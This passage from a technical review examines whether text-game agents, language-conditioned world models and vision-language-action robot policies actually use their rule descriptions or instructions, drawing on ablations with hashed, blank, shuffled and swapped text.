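Real text raised the training score by 4.4 points, and nonsense text raised it by about 3, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the text meant. Cao and colleagues think the nonsense text made the agent explore more. In testing, the agent scored 0.9 points higher with real descriptions than with no text, with a standard error of about 1.1 on each score. The no-text agent's own score differed by more than that between two evaluations in the same paper, at 84.6% in one and 82.9% in the other.

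Cao and colleagues conclude that their agents have not achieved "true language grounding" and that their levels don't guarantee that an agent needs it. They suggest writing expert policies by hand, some of which use the descriptions, to measure how much the descriptions help before training a network. A run with scrambled text on PutNextLocal would also have been useful, because the real descriptions seemed to matter most there.

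### Text adventures with the words hashed

In a text adventure such as Zork I, the player reads about the current situation and types commands. The text mostly describes the situation rather than the rules, so experiments with these games are less direct evidence about how agents use rule descriptions. But they clearly show how well an agent can do when it treats text only as a label.

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained agents on twelve such games. The ordinary agent used a recurrent network to turn each observation and each available action into a vector. The hashed version gave each text a fixed random vector, so changing one word produced an unrelated vector. A third agent encoded the actions normally but received only the name of its location as its observation.

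The hashed agent earned 25% of the available points on average, the ordinary agent 21%, and the agent that saw only the location 12%. In the game Pentari, hashing nearly doubled the score, from 26.5 to 51.9 out of 70. Hashing lowered the score only in Zork I, from 39.4 to 35.5 out of 350.

Each agent practised and was scored on the same game, where the same texts came up repeatedly. A random code for each text was therefore enough for the agent to recognise a situation and remember what had worked. The location's name was not enough, because many different situations can arise in one room. Hashing may even have helped by keeping similar texts apart. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* that it takes only one word to mention that the player is carrying a lantern, but this can decide whether the next move is fatal.

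Yao and colleagues largely agree with the obvious objection that these games test memory, and they recommend training on one set of games and testing on another. They also took the text-processing part of each agent trained on Zork I and trained a new decision-making part for it on Zork III. The ordinary agent's text-processing part transferred even less well than random codes. The transfer worked much better for an agent that had also been trained to work out which action came between two successive observations. So the ordinary agent had learned to use its texts in Zork I, but little about language that was useful elsewhere.

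Gu and colleagues also found a limit to memorisation within a single game. Their agent earned 36% of the available points across six games when it combined ordinary text processing with a hash of the wider situation, and 21% with the hash alone. When it was given just a code identifying the exact state of the game, it earned 22%. They note that the earlier hashed agent encoded the current message, the location and the inventory separately, so two situations with the same inventory shared part of their encoding. A single code for the whole state removes this overlap, so the agent has to learn about every situation from scratch.

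Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested hashed agents with unfamiliar words. The agents had to tidy a house by putting objects where they belong. These are their scores, as a fraction of the maximum:

| How the agent processes text | Familiar vocabulary | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.58 | 0.15 |
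| Pretrained word vectors | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| ALBERT, a pretrained language model | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, another pretrained language model | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Random codes did as well as word vectors that reflect meaning when the vocabulary was familiar, but the scores differed widely when it was new. The pretrained models had an advantage with new vocabulary because they already knew many of the words and where people usually keep things, so their scores don't show that they learned word meanings by playing.

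Training can also damage such knowledge. Gruppi and colleagues kept the two language models fixed for the results in the table. When they instead fine-tuned RoBERTa on reward from Zork I, its representation of "bloody axe" moved closer to that of "kitchen", because the two occur together in a rewarded part of the game. The representation had lost some of its meaning, and the agent did worse when the researchers reworded the game. Something similar seems to happen with newer language-model agents. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that small models trained by reinforcement learning performed well under many rewordings of their instructions, but failed much more often when a synonym replaced the name of the object.

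### Combining the ablation with new rules

A retraining ablation alone can't show whether an agent reads the text or uses each sentence as a label. In the tile room with equal odds and no way around, an agent that reads the sentence and an agent that has memorised a response to each sentence have the same gain of 0.5 over an agent trained without text.

A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. The text may have added little useful information, as on the easy level of BabyAI++, or the agent may have failed to learn from it, as the joined-summaries agent apparently did on PutNextLocal. An agent may even rely heavily on text that makes it perform worse, as FiLM probably did.

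Comparing agents trained on real and hashed manuals would be more informative if the experimenter also tested them on new rules. If both agents did equally well in familiar games, success in those games wouldn't require reading. If the agent with real manuals then did better under new combinations of familiar words, the difference would have to come from the words. The experiment by Gruppi and colleagues is roughly similar, but it uses descriptions of situations instead of rules and tests new vocabulary instead of new combinations of familiar words.

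PutNextLocal would be a good place to try this with rule descriptions. One could train the attention agent several times on each of real, shuffled and hashed text, then score only the rooms that contain a new pairing of colour and type. If real text kept an advantage close to 16 points in those rooms, extra layers, more varied exploration and memorised sentences would be poor explanations for it.

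## World models that predict what the text describes

An agent's win rate depends on how well it reads the manual, but also on other skills, such as dodging enemies and reaching the goal in time. Predictions can test reading more directly. Suppose the manual for a game of Messenger describes a ferry that chases the agent, and the ferry starts four squares to the agent's right. A model that interprets the description correctly should predict, before it has seen the ferry move, that the ferry will step left.

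A model without the manual might give equal probability to a step left, a step right and no step. If the ferry steps left, the model's error is −log₂(1/3), or about 1.58 bits. A model that gave the step left a probability of 0.9 has an error of only 0.15 bits. A few steps later, both models may predict equally well because the ferry is visibly chasing the agent, so the earliest predictions are the most informative. The ferry also has to move differently than it did in training, or the model could predict its next step from what it learned in training without using the manual.

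### How an agent learns inside a world model

A world model is a network that learns to predict what happens next. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, write a version that receives a manual ℓ as

M(s′, r′, d′ | h, ℓ)

Here h is the history of the episode so far, s′ is the next state, r′ is the next reward, and d′ is whether the episode ends. Training adjusts the network's weights to give a higher probability to what actually came next in recorded episodes. The network can learn something from every step, even in a game where the only reward comes at the end.

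The policy can then train inside the model. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result and the reward, and the policy learns from the predicted reward as it would from a real one. If the model's predictions don't follow the manual's rules, the policy learns to play by the wrong rules.

Lin, Du and colleagues argue in *Learning to Model the World With Language* (2023) that prediction also makes it easier to learn what sentences mean. In their example, someone tells a household robot that the bowls are already put away. If the robot is cleaning up, it should move on to the next job, and if it is serving dinner, it should fetch the bowls. The right action depends on the task, but in both cases the sentence helps the robot predict what it will find in the cupboard.

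### Predicting an expert's next move

Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained a network to make predictions before training it with ordinary reinforcement learning, in a method called language dynamics distillation. They first trained the network on recorded games and their texts to predict the next observation. They kept a frozen copy as a teacher, then trained the network to play from reward, with a penalty when its internal representations drifted from the teacher's.

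For Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM) and Messenger, the recordings came from 10,000 games by agents that already played well. On held-out games in both environments, the method did better than learning from reward alone and better than a network first trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs.

However, the recordings don't include the expert's actions, so the network has to predict what the expert will do as well as how the game will respond. In Messenger, the expert walks towards the message, and the manual helps the network predict this by identifying who has it. In the version of RTFM that Zhong and colleagues used, the monsters don't move, so nearly every change on the grid comes from the expert. The network may therefore have learned more from the text about how a good player behaves than about how the environment behaves.

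Zhong and colleagues also removed text from the prediction stage in two other environments, the dungeon game NetHack and a street-navigation task, and the agents did worse. But this text reported nearby events or described the surroundings, so the results are evidence about captions rather than rule descriptions.

### Dynalang and the limits of prediction as training

Lin and colleagues' agent, Dynalang, receives text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, alongside the images. It builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code. Dynalang's code must contain enough information to reconstruct both the image and the token. The policy learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps, and a second network estimates the reward that would come after them. In Messenger, the agent receives the whole manual before the game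 begins and has to keep its contents in memory.

HomeGrid, an environment built by Lin and colleagues, includes descriptions of its rules. In each episode, the environment randomly picks which of three actions opens each rubbish bin, and a wrong action disables the bin temporarily or permanently. Some agents received hints that named the right action. Dynalang scored higher with these hints than with task instructions alone. A comparison agent without a world model scored lower when it received more kinds of language.

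The hints helped Dynalang, but this doesn't show that it could combine familiar words in new ways. Three kinds of bin and three actions allow only nine facts, and Lin and colleagues don't report keeping any out of training, so the agent could have memorised a response to each one.

Lin and colleagues' results for Messenger also come from training games, where Dynalang learned faster than EMMA and did better in the hardest stage. Nguyen and Lee retrained Dynalang with the published code and tested it on unseen games, where it almost certainly won 3%, 4% and 3% of games in the three stages. Their table lists these win rates as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03, although its other numbers are percentages. Each result averages five runs of 1,000 games, so a percentage would have to be a multiple of 0.02, which 0.03 is not.

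An agent that walked to entities at random would win about a third of the games in stage 1. Like txt2π, which won 2.5% of them, Dynalang had probably memorised the roles each entity usually had. Learning to predict doesn't prevent this, because a model can also predict its training games well by remembering that the dog is usually an enemy. Nguyen and Lee suggest that Dynalang failed because it has no explicit mechanism for linking sentences to entities. They skipped the curriculum that Lin and colleagues used, which may have hurt the later stages but can't explain the result in stage 1.

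### Reader plans by searching through predicted games

Dainese and colleagues built a world model for RTFM, called Reader, and used it to plan during play. Before each move, Reader runs 400 simulations of what might follow and chooses the action that leads to the best predicted results. One network predicts how the grid will change, and another predicts the reward:

p(z′ | s, a) and p(r′ | s, s′, a, m, g)

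Here z′ is a code for the next state, m is the manual, and g is the goal. The first network receives neither m nor g, since the monsters move the same way whatever the manual contains. The text is needed only to predict whether a fight ends in a win or a loss.

These are the percentages of games that Reader won under new rules:

| Manual | One monster | Two monsters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording, fixed order | 99 | 50 |
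| Fixed wording, shuffled sentences | 85 | 47 |
| Varied wording, fixed order | 79 | 24 |
| Varied wording, shuffled sentences | 63 | 24 |
| Guessing (calculated) | 50 | 25 |
| Search with the real game instead of a model | 97 | 83 |

A search program that could try out moves in the real game won 83% of the games with two monsters (last row), so movement and chance account for only a modest share of Reader's losses there. Most of the losses must come from errors in the model. With varied wording and two monsters, Reader did no better than guessing.

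Dainese and colleagues also replaced the reward network, which they had adapted from txt2π, with a standard transformer. The average win rate rose from 63% to 79% across the four versions with a fixed sentence order, but fell from 55% to 37% across the four shuffled versions, where guessing would average 37.5%. The transformer apparently learned to look up each fact by its position in the text and couldn't find it anywhere else, so it needed very little reading to do well with new rules in a fixed order.

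Reader's plans also give some evidence that it uses the goal text. Dainese and colleagues kept the position and the manual the same but changed the team to defeat, and Reader planned a route to a different monster. They present this as an illustration and don't count how often it happens.

After training on about a million frames, Reader did better in five of the eight versions than txt2π did after a hundred million. But half of Reader's training games came from a search program with access to the real game, so they included many more wins than a beginner's games would.

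### Predicting games with new facts

Zhang and colleagues tested predictions directly, using a benchmark called Messenger-WM, which is based on stage 2 of Messenger. The training data are about 100,000 recorded games played by simple programs written to do different things, such as win, avoid the enemy, or walk straight into it. The model is therefore trained on the results of bad moves as well as good ones.

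There are three kinds of test game:

- **NewCombo.** The three entities never appeared together in training, but each has a role and movement that it also had there.
- **NewAttr.** The three entities did appear together, but each now has a new role, a new movement, or both.
- **NewAll.** The group of entities is new, and so are their attributes.

NewAttr and NewAll resemble the purple traps. For example, the model may have to predict a fleeing mage after seeing only mages that chase.

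Zhang and colleagues' model, EMMA-LWM, uses EMMA's attention to find the sentence about each entity and adds the result to that entity's symbol. A transformer then predicts the entities' positions, the reward and whether the game ends. They compared it with the same model without a manual and with a standard transformer that attends to the whole manual. A fourth model used ChatGPT to match sentences to entities, and a fifth received the correct match along with a simplified description, such as "mage fleeing goal".

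In the most revealing test, each model received only the starting position, the manual (if it used one), and the list of actions that the agent would take. It had to imagine the rest of the game. The table gives the average error in the distance between the agent and an entity, and the share of predicted rewards and penalties that were correct:

| World model | Distance error, NewCombo | Distance error, NewAttr | Distance error, NewAll | Correct rewards, NewAll |
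|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 2.04 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 15% |
| ChatGPT matches the sentences | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 25% |
| Standard transformer | 0.82 | 1.48 | 1.68 | 50% |
| EMMA-LWM | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 70% |
| Given the correct facts | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 77% |

In NewAll, EMMA-LWM closed about 82% of the gap in distance error between the model without a manual and the one given the correct facts. It couldn't have inferred the movements from observation, since it was given only the starting position, and patterns learned in training would have misled it. This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn how phrases like "fleeing from you" describe behaviour, and apply them to an entity that hasn't behaved that way before.

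The model without a manual showed those habits in a game where a whale carrying the message chases the agent. It mistook the whale for an enemy and predicted that touching it would end the game.

The May 2023 version of ChatGPT identified all three entities in 88% of the NewAll games, yet the world model that relied on it predicted movements barely better than one with no manual. Finding the right sentence evidently wasn't enough, because the model also had to learn which words in it described the movement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning this is easier when a model learns to find the right sentence at the same time. The standard transformer's results varied between training runs, with some as good as EMMA-LWM's and others as bad as those of the model without a manual.

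Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the first part of a real game and had them predict the rest. EMMA-LWM predicted better after a single step than the model without a manual did after a third of the game.

Better predictions also produced better policies. Zhang and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the models, with an expert suggesting good actions for the simulated situations, then tested them in the real games, where a win is worth 1.5. In NewAll, the average score was −0.21 with the model that had no manual, 0.62 with EMMA-LWM and 0.91 with the model given the correct facts. The expert already knew how to win, so these scores don't measure reading alone. But every policy had the same kind of help, so the differences between them should come mainly from the models.

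### LED-WM adds movement to the lookup

Nguyen and Lee's agent, LED-WM (Language-aware Encoder for Dreamer World Model), needs no expert and no search during play. It replaces DreamerV3's observation encoder with one that matches each entity to a sentence using the entity's symbol and movement.

The movement feature is the dot product D from the first section, which is near 1 when an entity flees and near −1 when it chases. Suppose the agent is at (2, 3) and a ferry moves from (6, 3) to (5, 3). The direction from the agent to the ferry is (1, 0) and the ferry's movement is (−1, 0), so D = −1. If the ferry had moved to (7, 3), D would be 1. If the ferry approaches at an angle, moving from (6, 7) to (5, 7), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and D = −0.6.

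LED-WM keeps a list Dᵢ of these values for each entity i. It combines the list with a vector bᵢ for the entity's symbol to form a query, and computes a key and a value from the vector sⱼ of each sentence:

qᵢ = MLP([bᵢ, Dᵢ]), kⱼ = MLP(sⱼ), vⱼ = W_v sⱼ

MLP stands for a small neural network, and W_v is a learned matrix. As in EMMA, the entity's new representation is a weighted mixture of the values, with d the length of the query:

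γᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), eᵢ = Σⱼ γᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a game contains two planes, and the chasing plane's query scores 3 against the sentence about a chasing plane and 0 against the sentence about a fleeing one. The weights are then about 0.95 and 0.05, so eᵢ comes almost entirely from the first sentence. EMMA would give both planes the same mixture of the two sentences.

LED-WM's designers have therefore done part of the movement grounding by hand. The model still has to learn that a value of −1 goes with a phrase like "heading closer", but it doesn't have to discover that the change in distance from the agent is the relevant feature. Its success with movement words is therefore weaker evidence of grounding than the same success by a model that received only positions.

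Nguyen and Lee fill the feature's entries for future steps with −1, the same value as for a direct chase. At the start of a game, every entity's list therefore looks like a chaser's, and the network can distinguish entities only by their symbols.

### A large gap between familiar and new movements

Nguyen and Lee tested LED-WM on two versions of stage 2. The test games in S2-dev keep the training mix of movements (one chaser, one fleeing entity and one stationary) but have new roles, while those in the ordinary stage 2 can also have new mixes, such as three chasers. These are the percentages of unseen games won, with conceptual reinforcement learning (CRL) and EMMA for comparison:

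| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2, familiar mix (S2-dev) | Stage 2, new mixes | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-WM | 100 | 96.6 | 51.6 | 34.97 |
| CRL | 88 | – | 76 | 32 |
| EMMA, with curriculum | 85 | – | 85 | 10 |
| Dynalang | 3 | – | 4 | 3 |

The figures for EMMA are the test results that Hanjie and colleagues reported, not the training results in Nguyen and Lee's table. With the correct figures, LED-WM leads EMMA by about 25 points in stage 3 instead of 13, and trails it by about 33 points in stage 2 instead of 43.

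LED-WM handled new roles almost perfectly in S2-dev, where the mix of movements was familiar, but scored 45 points lower when the mix was new. Nguyen and Lee suggest that it had learned spurious correlations from the single mix of movements in training and from links between entities and roles. Those links can't explain the gap on their own, though, because they are just as misleading in S2-dev.

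The movement feature may be part of the problem. The three entities in a training game always move differently, so the network can match each sentence to an entity by movement and rely little on names. This doesn't work with three chasers. The explanation would fit EMMA's 85%, since EMMA can't use movement to choose a sentence. But EMMA won only 45% of these games when Peng and colleagues trained it without the easier first stage, so there must be other causes of failure. LED-WM's policy may also have interpreted the manual correctly but never been trained to escape from three chasers. LED-WM's attention weights in such games could help to distinguish these explanations.

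In stage 3, LED-WM won 35% of the time, above the 25% limit for an agent that matches by names alone, so it probably used movement. Hanjie and colleagues' agent did far better, winning 80% of the time when given the correct matches.

LED-WM did much better on Messenger-WM, where the training games contain several mixes of movement. It scored 1.31 on NewCombo, 1.15 on NewAttr and 1.16 on NewAll, out of a possible 1.5. A score of 1.16 corresponds to winning about 85% of games, if few games run out of time. EMMA-LWM's best scores on the same tests were 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62, but the comparison is uneven because LED-WM learned from 10 million steps of its own play, while EMMA-LWM learned from a fixed set of recordings.

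These scores again measure how well a policy performs. Nguyen and Lee removed the part of DreamerV3 that reconstructs observations because it made the policy generalise less well. LED-WM therefore predicts rewards, episode endings and internal codes, but it does not produce a picture in which one could check the ferry's next position.

The paper tests the world model indirectly, by letting the policy practise in the model's simulation of each new game before playing the game itself. The average score rose from 1.448 to 1.451 in S2-dev and from −0.11 to −0.01 in stage 3. The first gain is tiny, and the second is smaller than the variation between runs (0.12). The paper reports no result for the new movement mixes, where accurate predictions would have helped most.

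### Larger models and a different kind of text

Many newer world models also take text as input, but the text usually describes a task or an action. In *Tiresias*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 142,987 episodes of navigation, robot manipulation, video games and driving, each with instructions such as to pass a parked van and stop at a white door. They held out whole sources of data, which tests whether a model copes with unfamiliar scenes but not whether it can follow a new rule. *LaLa-World* (2026) replaces the numerical codes for actions with sentences, so that one model can learn from several kinds of robot.

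*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that language-conditioned world models for robots concentrate on realistic images, which sometimes makes their predictions less physically consistent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that language models can predict plausible sequences without having learned accurately what each action causes. A video model given an instruction to push a box could therefore produce a convincing video in which the box slides no further on a floor the text describes as slippery than on an ordinary one.

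## Robot policies given blank, garbled or swapped instructions

Robots that act on language usually receive instructions, such as "put the bowl on the stove", rather than descriptions of how their surroundings behave. Most also learn by imitation, without any reward. A person steers a robot arm through each task a few dozen times, and a network learns to reproduce the movements. Experiments on these robots are therefore only indirect evidence about agents that read rule descriptions, but they are relevant because both kinds of agent can take the same shortcut. If every training scene comes with a single instruction, the network can reproduce the right movements from the picture alone, much as an agent in the tile room could look at the colour of the walls instead of reading the sentence.

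Similar controls date back at least to 2019, when Thomason and colleagues showed that agents navigating buildings from written directions could score surprisingly well without the directions or without the images. Hu and colleagues found the same year that removing the images improved the performance of some of these agents in unfamiliar buildings.

Most of the newer policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They usually build on a pretrained vision-language model. OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 are three that appear repeatedly below.

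### Scenes that give away the task

Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks each, which differ in how much information the instruction adds to the camera image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes three of them. In the Object suite, the robot must put one item, such as a bottle of salad dressing, in a basket. Each target item has its own arrangement of other items around it, so the layout largely reveals the task. In the Spatial suite, the goal is always the same and only the starting positions differ. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a single scene, so only the instruction shows whether the task is, for example, to turn on the stove or to put the bowl on it. The fourth suite, Long, has tasks with more steps.

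The tests also closely resemble the training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a test task normally has the same instruction, objects and success condition as a training task, with only slight changes to the objects' positions. A policy can therefore score highly by repeating memorised movements, as long as it selects the right ones for the task.

### Removing the instruction

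Several groups have measured how well policies do without the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, deleted it when testing three finished policies. Lian and colleagues trained a model without it from the start. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, included a version without the instruction in a study of a small policy that generates its movements in one step. The table gives success rates with and without the instruction, in percent:

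| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fang and colleagues) | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
| π0 (Fang and colleagues) | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5 (Fang and colleagues) | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |
| Model trained without text (Lian and colleagues) | 97.8 → 90.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 97.4 → 9.8 | 92.0 → 86.0 |
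| One-step policy (Chen and colleagues) | 96.4 → 82.0 | 99.6 → 97.2 | 96.8 → 8.8 | 85.2 → 55.2 |

Most of the Goal scores without the instruction are close to 10%, which is what a policy would get by always doing the same task out of the ten. Xie and Alanwar saw OpenVLA-OFT do this when they gave it an empty or unreadable instruction. It defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

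The Object scores are harder to interpret. The model trained without text succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the instruction is almost unnecessary in this suite. OpenVLA-OFT does as well without the instruction at test time as with it, so it evidently doesn't rely on it there. But π0's success rate drops from 98.8% to 26.8% when the instruction is blank, even though the picture contains enough information to succeed. π0 may have relied on the instruction, or the unfamiliar blank input may have disrupted it.

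Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on Object with a blank instruction as with the original one. They report that only its score on Long fell significantly. This is hard to reconcile with their table, where the policy loses about 88 points on Goal and fewer than 10 on Long.

The experiment was prompted by OpenVLA-OFT's surprising success with reworded instructions. It completed 81.5% of tasks with them, compared with 97.1% normally. One rewrite turned "push the plate to the front of the stove" into an instruction to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards an "area designated for cooking heat adjustment". The tests with blank instructions suggested that the policy often didn't need the language at all, rather than that it understood language very well. Robustness to rewording is therefore poor evidence that a policy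 reads its instructions unless it also fails when they are missing.

Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction to pick up the salad dressing with strings such as "xxx". The robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they restored the instruction but removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. The last two tests are about vision more than language, and suggest that the policy had learned to move to a place without checking what was there. These are individual examples without success rates, and they involve the kind of task in which a blank instruction also makes little difference to some policies.

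### A task number instead of a sentence

A policy that needs its instruction may still use it only as a label. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant control in *TurboVLA*. They trained a compact policy on all forty LIBERO tasks, using BERT, a small pretrained text model, to process the instruction. In a second version, they replaced the sentence with a task number, which the network turned into a learned vector. The number identifies the task but contains no words, much like the hashed texts in the text-adventure experiments.

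| Input | Average success | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 68.5% | 99.8% | – | – |
| Task number | 96.6% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Sentence | 97.6% | 100% | 98.2% | 95.2% |

The sentence adds 29.1 points to the average, and the number alone adds 28.1. Xie and colleagues take the one-point difference as a sign that the meaning of the instruction helps. It may, but with 2,000 test episodes per average, the difference is slightly less than twice its standard error. More than half of the difference comes from the Long suite.

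This control shows that a policy can get almost the full LIBERO score by using each instruction as a label. It doesn't show that the policy given sentences uses them this way. A sentence could describe a new task beyond the original 40, while an unfamiliar task number would mean nothing to the policy. An ordinary LIBERO score doesn't measure whether the policy could follow such a sentence.

### Giving the robot a different task

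A swapped instruction is a better test than a blank one of whether a robot follows the text. Researchers can see which of two tasks the robot carries out, whereas a blank instruction gives it nothing to follow.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, by writing new instructions for LIBERO scenes. The robot might have to pick up an object that had only been part of the background in training. They recorded how often it completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene:

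| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three policies did the old task far more often than the new one. This could be partly because they lacked the skill to handle the new objects. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from some scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the policies had some of the skills they needed but often went for the familiar object instead.

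The results for π0 also show that a policy can depend on text without following it. On the part of the benchmark based on the Object suite, π0 never completed the new task but completed the old one 45% of the time. With a blank instruction on the original Object suite, it succeeded only 26.8% of the time. The tasks aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but π0 may need some sentence to act normally even when it doesn't follow it.

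LIBERO-CF has no counterpart to the Goal suite, where a single scene had many instructions in training, but Xie and Alanwar included that case. They started the robot in the scene for one task and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. Both instructions came from training, so the robot had already learned to carry out each one in some scene. The simulator recorded which task the robot completed first.

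They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, including those in which they blurred the camera images or left the instruction unswapped, and 5,400 with π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT, they used published versions trained on one suite each and another trained on all four. These are the results for swapped instructions in their original wording:

| Policy | Goal: instructed task | Object: instructed task | Object: scene's usual task |
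|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on one suite | 97% | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four | 98% | 0% | – |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 30% |

The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites followed nearly every swapped instruction in the Goal scene and none in the Object scenes. Since the same weights produced both results, the difference between the Goal and Object versions can't be explained simply by one having learned to use instructions and the other not. The network trained on all four suites had learned when the instruction mattered, or at least which scenes required it.

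In the Object scenes, a robot that understood the swapped instruction might still fail because the named object was in an unfamiliar place. Zhou and colleagues found that moving an object by more than about 0.2 units reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. This can't explain why OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task instead of trying to reach the new object. It might explain some of the failures of π0.5, which completed neither task in 42% of episodes. Behaviour alone also doesn't show whether OpenVLA-OFT still represents the swapped instruction internally, but experimenters can investigate this by copying activations from one run to another.

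In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026; not the Dynalang group) kept the instruction and the robot's position fixed and changed the picture instead. Their policy had a vision-language model with about a billion parameters and learned only short movements in one direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. With the usual picture, it moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% without a picture, 66% with an unrelated picture of the same scene, and 35% with a picture from a movement in the opposite direction.

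Moving at random would give 50%, so the last picture must have led the robot away from its instruction. But a policy that relied only on the picture would probably have scored close to zero, so either the instruction still had some influence or the conflict made the movements erratic. The score of 63% without a picture is weaker evidence, because the policy had never had to act without one.

### Following language when the scene is ambiguous

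In the Goal suite, where one scene has ten possible tasks, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 clearly rely on the instruction. Both followed 97% of swapped instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT did equally well when Xie and Alanwar reworded them. With about 30% of the words deleted, OpenVLA-OFT did the instructed task 67% of the time and π0.5 77%, and with unreadable text both fell to roughly 10%. These results are the best evidence against the general conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that current policies largely ignore language. Fei and colleagues, for example, write that almost all of the models they tested ignore their instructions.

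Xie and Alanwar propose that a policy gives an instruction weight roughly in proportion to the information the instruction adds to the scene. This fits the results from the three suites they tested, although they note that it is only a correlation. They also tried to test the idea directly, with a surprising result.

The original OpenVLA model was trained on the Goal tasks twice. In one run, every training image had a small coloured square in the corner, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The policy could therefore have learned to identify the task from the square and ignore the text. The other run had no squares. Both policies were then tested with swapped instructions while the square still indicated the original task.

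One policy was trained on images in which a square always identified the task. It followed 92% of the swapped instructions, and the policy trained without squares followed 93%. When the instruction was unreadable, the first policy did the task indicated by the square only 7–8% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing from the squares.

This result counts against Lian and colleagues' pessimism about ordinary imitation learning. With the squares, the conditional mutual information between action and instruction was zero in training, yet the policy learned to follow the instruction, even when the square and the text disagreed. A network trained on correlated data can therefore learn to rely on the other cue instead of the text, but it does not necessarily do so.

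Xie and Alanwar suggest that the pretrained model could already use instructions well enough to fit the training data without learning what the squares meant. In the Object suite, the visual part of the network already represents the layout, so the model may learn to use the picture more readily than the instruction. This explanation is plausible but rests on one artificial cue, and a larger or more natural cue might have produced a different result.

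A policy that follows a familiar instruction may still be using it as a label. Objects in the Goal scene stay in nearly the same places, so a policy can match ten sentences to ten memorised movements. The TurboVLA policy with task numbers scored 97.2% this way. The success with reworded instructions doesn't rule out this kind of matching.

New combinations of familiar instructions are a more revealing test, and the results are less favourable. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a robot could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both. They also report that the performance of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 nearly collapsed under small changes to the task, even when every part of the new task had appeared in training. These failures don't prove that the policies treat instructions only as labels, because a robot could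 understand an instruction and still lack the movements to carry it out. The 97% on Goal is still evidence that the policies rely on instructions, but there is little evidence that they can combine the words in new ways.

There are some signs of a broader ability. Fang and colleagues asked π0.5, running on a real robot, to pick up a cube or a basketball, neither of which had appeared in its final stage of training. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with the cube and 60% with the basketball. The model had probably learned these words and what the objects look like earlier in training, so this is mainly evidence that its prior knowledge can influence its actions. In four of the five failed attempts with the cube, it instead did something it had learned to do in that scene.

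### Separating the picture from the instruction

Lian and colleagues base their remedy, LangForce, on a decomposition of the policy. If o is the observation, l the instruction and a the action, Bayes' rule gives

π(a|o, l) = p(a|o) · p(l|a, o) / p(l|o)

The first factor, p(a|o), is the vision-only prior, the probability of the action given only the picture. The remaining ratio, the language term, measures how much better the action fits this instruction than expected from the picture alone.

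Suppose the ten Goal tasks are equally common, so p(l|o) is 0.1, and the robot reaches for the stove's knob only when told to turn on the stove. From the picture alone, the probability of reaching for the knob is 0.1. Seeing the robot reach for it identifies the instruction with certainty, so p(l|a, o) is 1 and the language term is 1/0.1 = 10. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1 that the robot reaches for the knob when told to turn on the stove. In an Object scene, the picture already reveals the instruction, so p(l|a, o) and p(l|o) are both 1. The language term is therefore 1, and the full policy is the same as the vision-only prior.

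Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 44.6% of episodes across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. With 50 episodes per task, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. A policy could therefore ignore nearly all of its instructions on this benchmark and score almost as well.

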